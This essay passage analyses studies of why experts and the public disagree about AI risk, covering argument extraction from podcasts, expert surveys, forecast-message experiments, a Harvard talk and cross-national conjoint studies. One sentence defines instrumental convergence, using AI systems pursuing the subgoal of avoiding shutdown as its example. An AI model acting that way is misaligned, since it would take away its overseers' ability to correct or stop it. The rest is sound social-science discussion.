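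Two language models each extracted the guests' arguments from the transcripts, and a third merged the results. The models then paired every optimistic argument on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. For each pair, they judged whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions and, if not, which premises were incompatible. Koçak and colleagues call an incompatibility a root if it would remain after the others were resolved. The table gives each type's approximate share of the disagreements, with its share of all premises in brackets. Disputes over definitions make up the rest.

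| | Extinction | Jobs | AI companions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
| Forecasts | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
| Current facts | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |
| Values | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) | 33% (26%) |

Guests spent much of their time on current facts but seldom disagreed about them. On extinction and jobs, values caused even less disagreement than their share of the premises would suggest. On AI companions, values caused more disagreement than their share would suggest, but this could be chance because that topic had only 65 optimistic and pessimistic conclusions.

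The category "what causes what" is broad and includes some disagreements about trust. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will spread widely and whether the labor market will recover without government help. The models classify these as causal disagreements, though a pollster might well record the same two opinions as trust and distrust in markets. Altman and Dalio also disagree about values, specifically whether a change that is good on average justifies urgent action for the people it hurts.

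The method probably understates such conflicts. Where a guest left a value unstated, the models supplied one that made the argument coherent. For most guests who discuss extinction, that value will be that extinction is unacceptable, so they will seem to agree. But two people who hold that value can still disagree about whether a cure for cancer is worth a 1 percent risk of extinction. Listing values as premises shows whether a guest holds a value, but not how much weight they give it.

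Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments. They found nothing invented and had no reservations about 196. This suggests the extraction was reliable, but the finding about values also depends on the later steps, in which models decided where two arguments diverged and which disagreement was the root.

The sample is also narrow. All the arguments come from one English-language podcast whose host, a computer scientist, often interviews engineers and scientists, and interviews about technology will include many causal claims. Koçak and colleagues cite the adversarial collaboration as independent support for their conclusion, but this support is weaker than it looks because a project that scores only probabilities is bound to find disagreement about probabilities.

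### Whether skeptics have heard the arguments

Another possible explanation is that many skeptics don't know the case for concern. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those contacted. It found that 63 percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue similar subgoals, such as avoiding shutdown. Experts who knew the idea better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Of those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 percent thought people could always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the others.

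A correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation, and a small group may be responsible for much of the correlation. About a tenth of the sample were AI safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated at 1.57, while academics rated it at 3.27. People who work on AI safety know its vocabulary and worry about AI, but they may have been worried before they learned the vocabulary.

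In a small experiment, Field also randomly assigned each expert one of four short passages to read, including a warning about alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention catastrophic risk. None of the passages had a significant effect on opinion. Only 87 people got far enough to be counted, or roughly 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. It also tested only five minutes of reading, so it can't show how years of familiarity with the subject affect opinion.

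### Telling the public what to expect

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*. Three groups each read that "transformative AI" would take over many jobs by a different date (2026, 2030 or 2060), and a control group read no forecast. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) reports that people who read any of the forecasts were more concerned about unemployment than the control group, but the earlier dates generally didn't cause more concern than the later ones. The forecasts didn't change support for job retraining, a universal basic income or limits on automation.

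It would be easy to conclude that forecasts don't affect policy preferences. But the messages hardly changed the forecasts. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* notes that the shorter timelines did not meaningfully alter people's views of when job losses would occur. To estimate how much a forecast affects a preference, we need to divide one change by the other:

effect of the forecast = change in support ÷ change in the forecast

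Suppose a message raises people's estimate of the chance of mass unemployment by 3 points and produces no measured change in support for retraining, with a margin of error of 6 points. A 10-point rise in the estimate could then change support by anything from −20 to +20 points. This calculation assumes that the message affects support only by changing the forecast. That assumption fails if the message affects support by making people anxious without changing what they expect.

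Several things could explain why Americans became more concerned without changing their policy views. They may not believe that their government could run a retraining program well, in which case the obstacle is trust. Or they may dislike a basic income for reasons unrelated to how many people need one.

A longer event did change some people's estimates. In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk at Harvard. Greg Kestin, a physicist there, then put counterarguments to him for half an hour before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers that 89 attendees gave before and after. The mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5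 to 56.9 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but that exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven broad ranges and a few different answers could move the median into the next range. Most attendees, 61 percent, didn't change their answer.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 attendees who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Before the event, familiarity with the subject was not significantly related to the estimates, unlike in Field's survey.

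These attendees had chosen to come to an evening event about a book with that title, and the speaker helped measure the effect. There was no control group, so some of the change may reflect pressure to agree with him. The question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. That makes the estimates much higher than those in other surveys, but it also keeps trust in regulators from affecting the answers, which few other surveys do.

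The event had the opposite problem to Menon and Zhang's experiment as a test of whether forecasts change preferences. Forecasts moved, but overall agreement had little room to rise, because 93 percent of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards 96 percent agreed, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 percent. Kestin and Soares don't report whether the people who moved to strong agreement were those whose estimates had risen.

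### Experiments in several countries

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between descriptions whose features the researcher varies at random. Because the features vary independently, the researcher can measure how much each one affects the choice. The earlier proposal to measure value weights by having people choose between two futures is similar.

The largest experiment of this kind is the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars with failed brakes. In a 2018 article in *Nature*, Edmond Awad and colleagues analyzed nearly 40 million choices by players in 233 countries and territories. Players in most places preferred to save the young over the old, but the preference was much weaker in a group of mainly Asian countries that included Japan and Indonesia. The game showed who would die in each case, so different forecasts can't easily explain the contrast. The players were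 self-selected, however, and a dilemma about pedestrians is much narrower than a judgment about AI as a whole.

Sönke Ehret's *Public preferences for governing AI technology* (2022) studies cross-national differences more directly, using a conjoint experiment in Germany, the United Kingdom, India, Chile and China on when people want to restrict or prohibit AI systems. A system's economic effects and ethical features both affected people's answers, but their relative importance varied considerably by country. This is some evidence that people in different countries weigh values differently, which the debates among Western experts gave little reason to expect.

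The two findings are compatible. People from similar backgrounds may argue mostly about forecasts because they already share most of their values. Among 22 people familiar with forecasting and AI, differences in how much they value privacy or social order may be too small to matter, even if they are large between Shanghai and Chicago. We therefore can't infer the source of a disagreement between groups from the source of one within a group. The Western debates are also mostly about extinction, while the Ipsos question is about products.

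A conjoint experiment could test whether different forecasts explain a gap in approval between countries. Suppose 70 percent of people in China and 50 percent in Germany approve of an AI system that screens job applicants. The researcher then adds to the description that independent tests found errors in 5 percent of cases. If approval becomes 60 percent in both countries, the two publics had been guessing different error rates. If it stays at 70 and 50, either they disagree about something else, such as whether a machine should make the decision, or they don't believe the tests.

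An international adversarial collaboration would pair, for example, Chinese optimists with American pessimists. They would need to look for questions whose answers would change their overall verdict on AI, and state how much harm they would accept for a given benefit, so that a conflict of values could show up in the scores. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* has already collected structured judgments from an international panel of experts, so organizing such a collaboration seems manageable. But Chinese participants might be reluctant to criticize a national project in front of foreigners.

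The most useful experiment on the general public would run a version of Menon and Zhang's in several countries, with a message strong enough to change what people expect. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a Swedish survey, has questions about the likelihood and timing of several AI scenarios that could measure those expectations, but it cautions that the reliability of such guesses is unclear. Suppose the experiment shows that lowering Americans' estimate of job losses by 10 points raises the share who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI by 2 points. If Chinese estimates are 20 points lower than American ones, giving Americans the Chinese estimate would close about 4 points of the 47-point gap. This is the Oaxaca-Blinder calculation with a slope estimated from an experiment instead of a correlation.

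The researcher would have to run the experiment in China too, because the same news might affect opinion more in one country than in the other. Comparing the two effects takes a large sample. With 1,000 people in each of the four groups (informed and uninformed, in each country) and a typical spread of answers on a scale from 0 to 100, the margin of error for the difference between the effects is almost 4 points. An experiment of that size could not reliably distinguish a 2-point effect in one country from no effect in the other.
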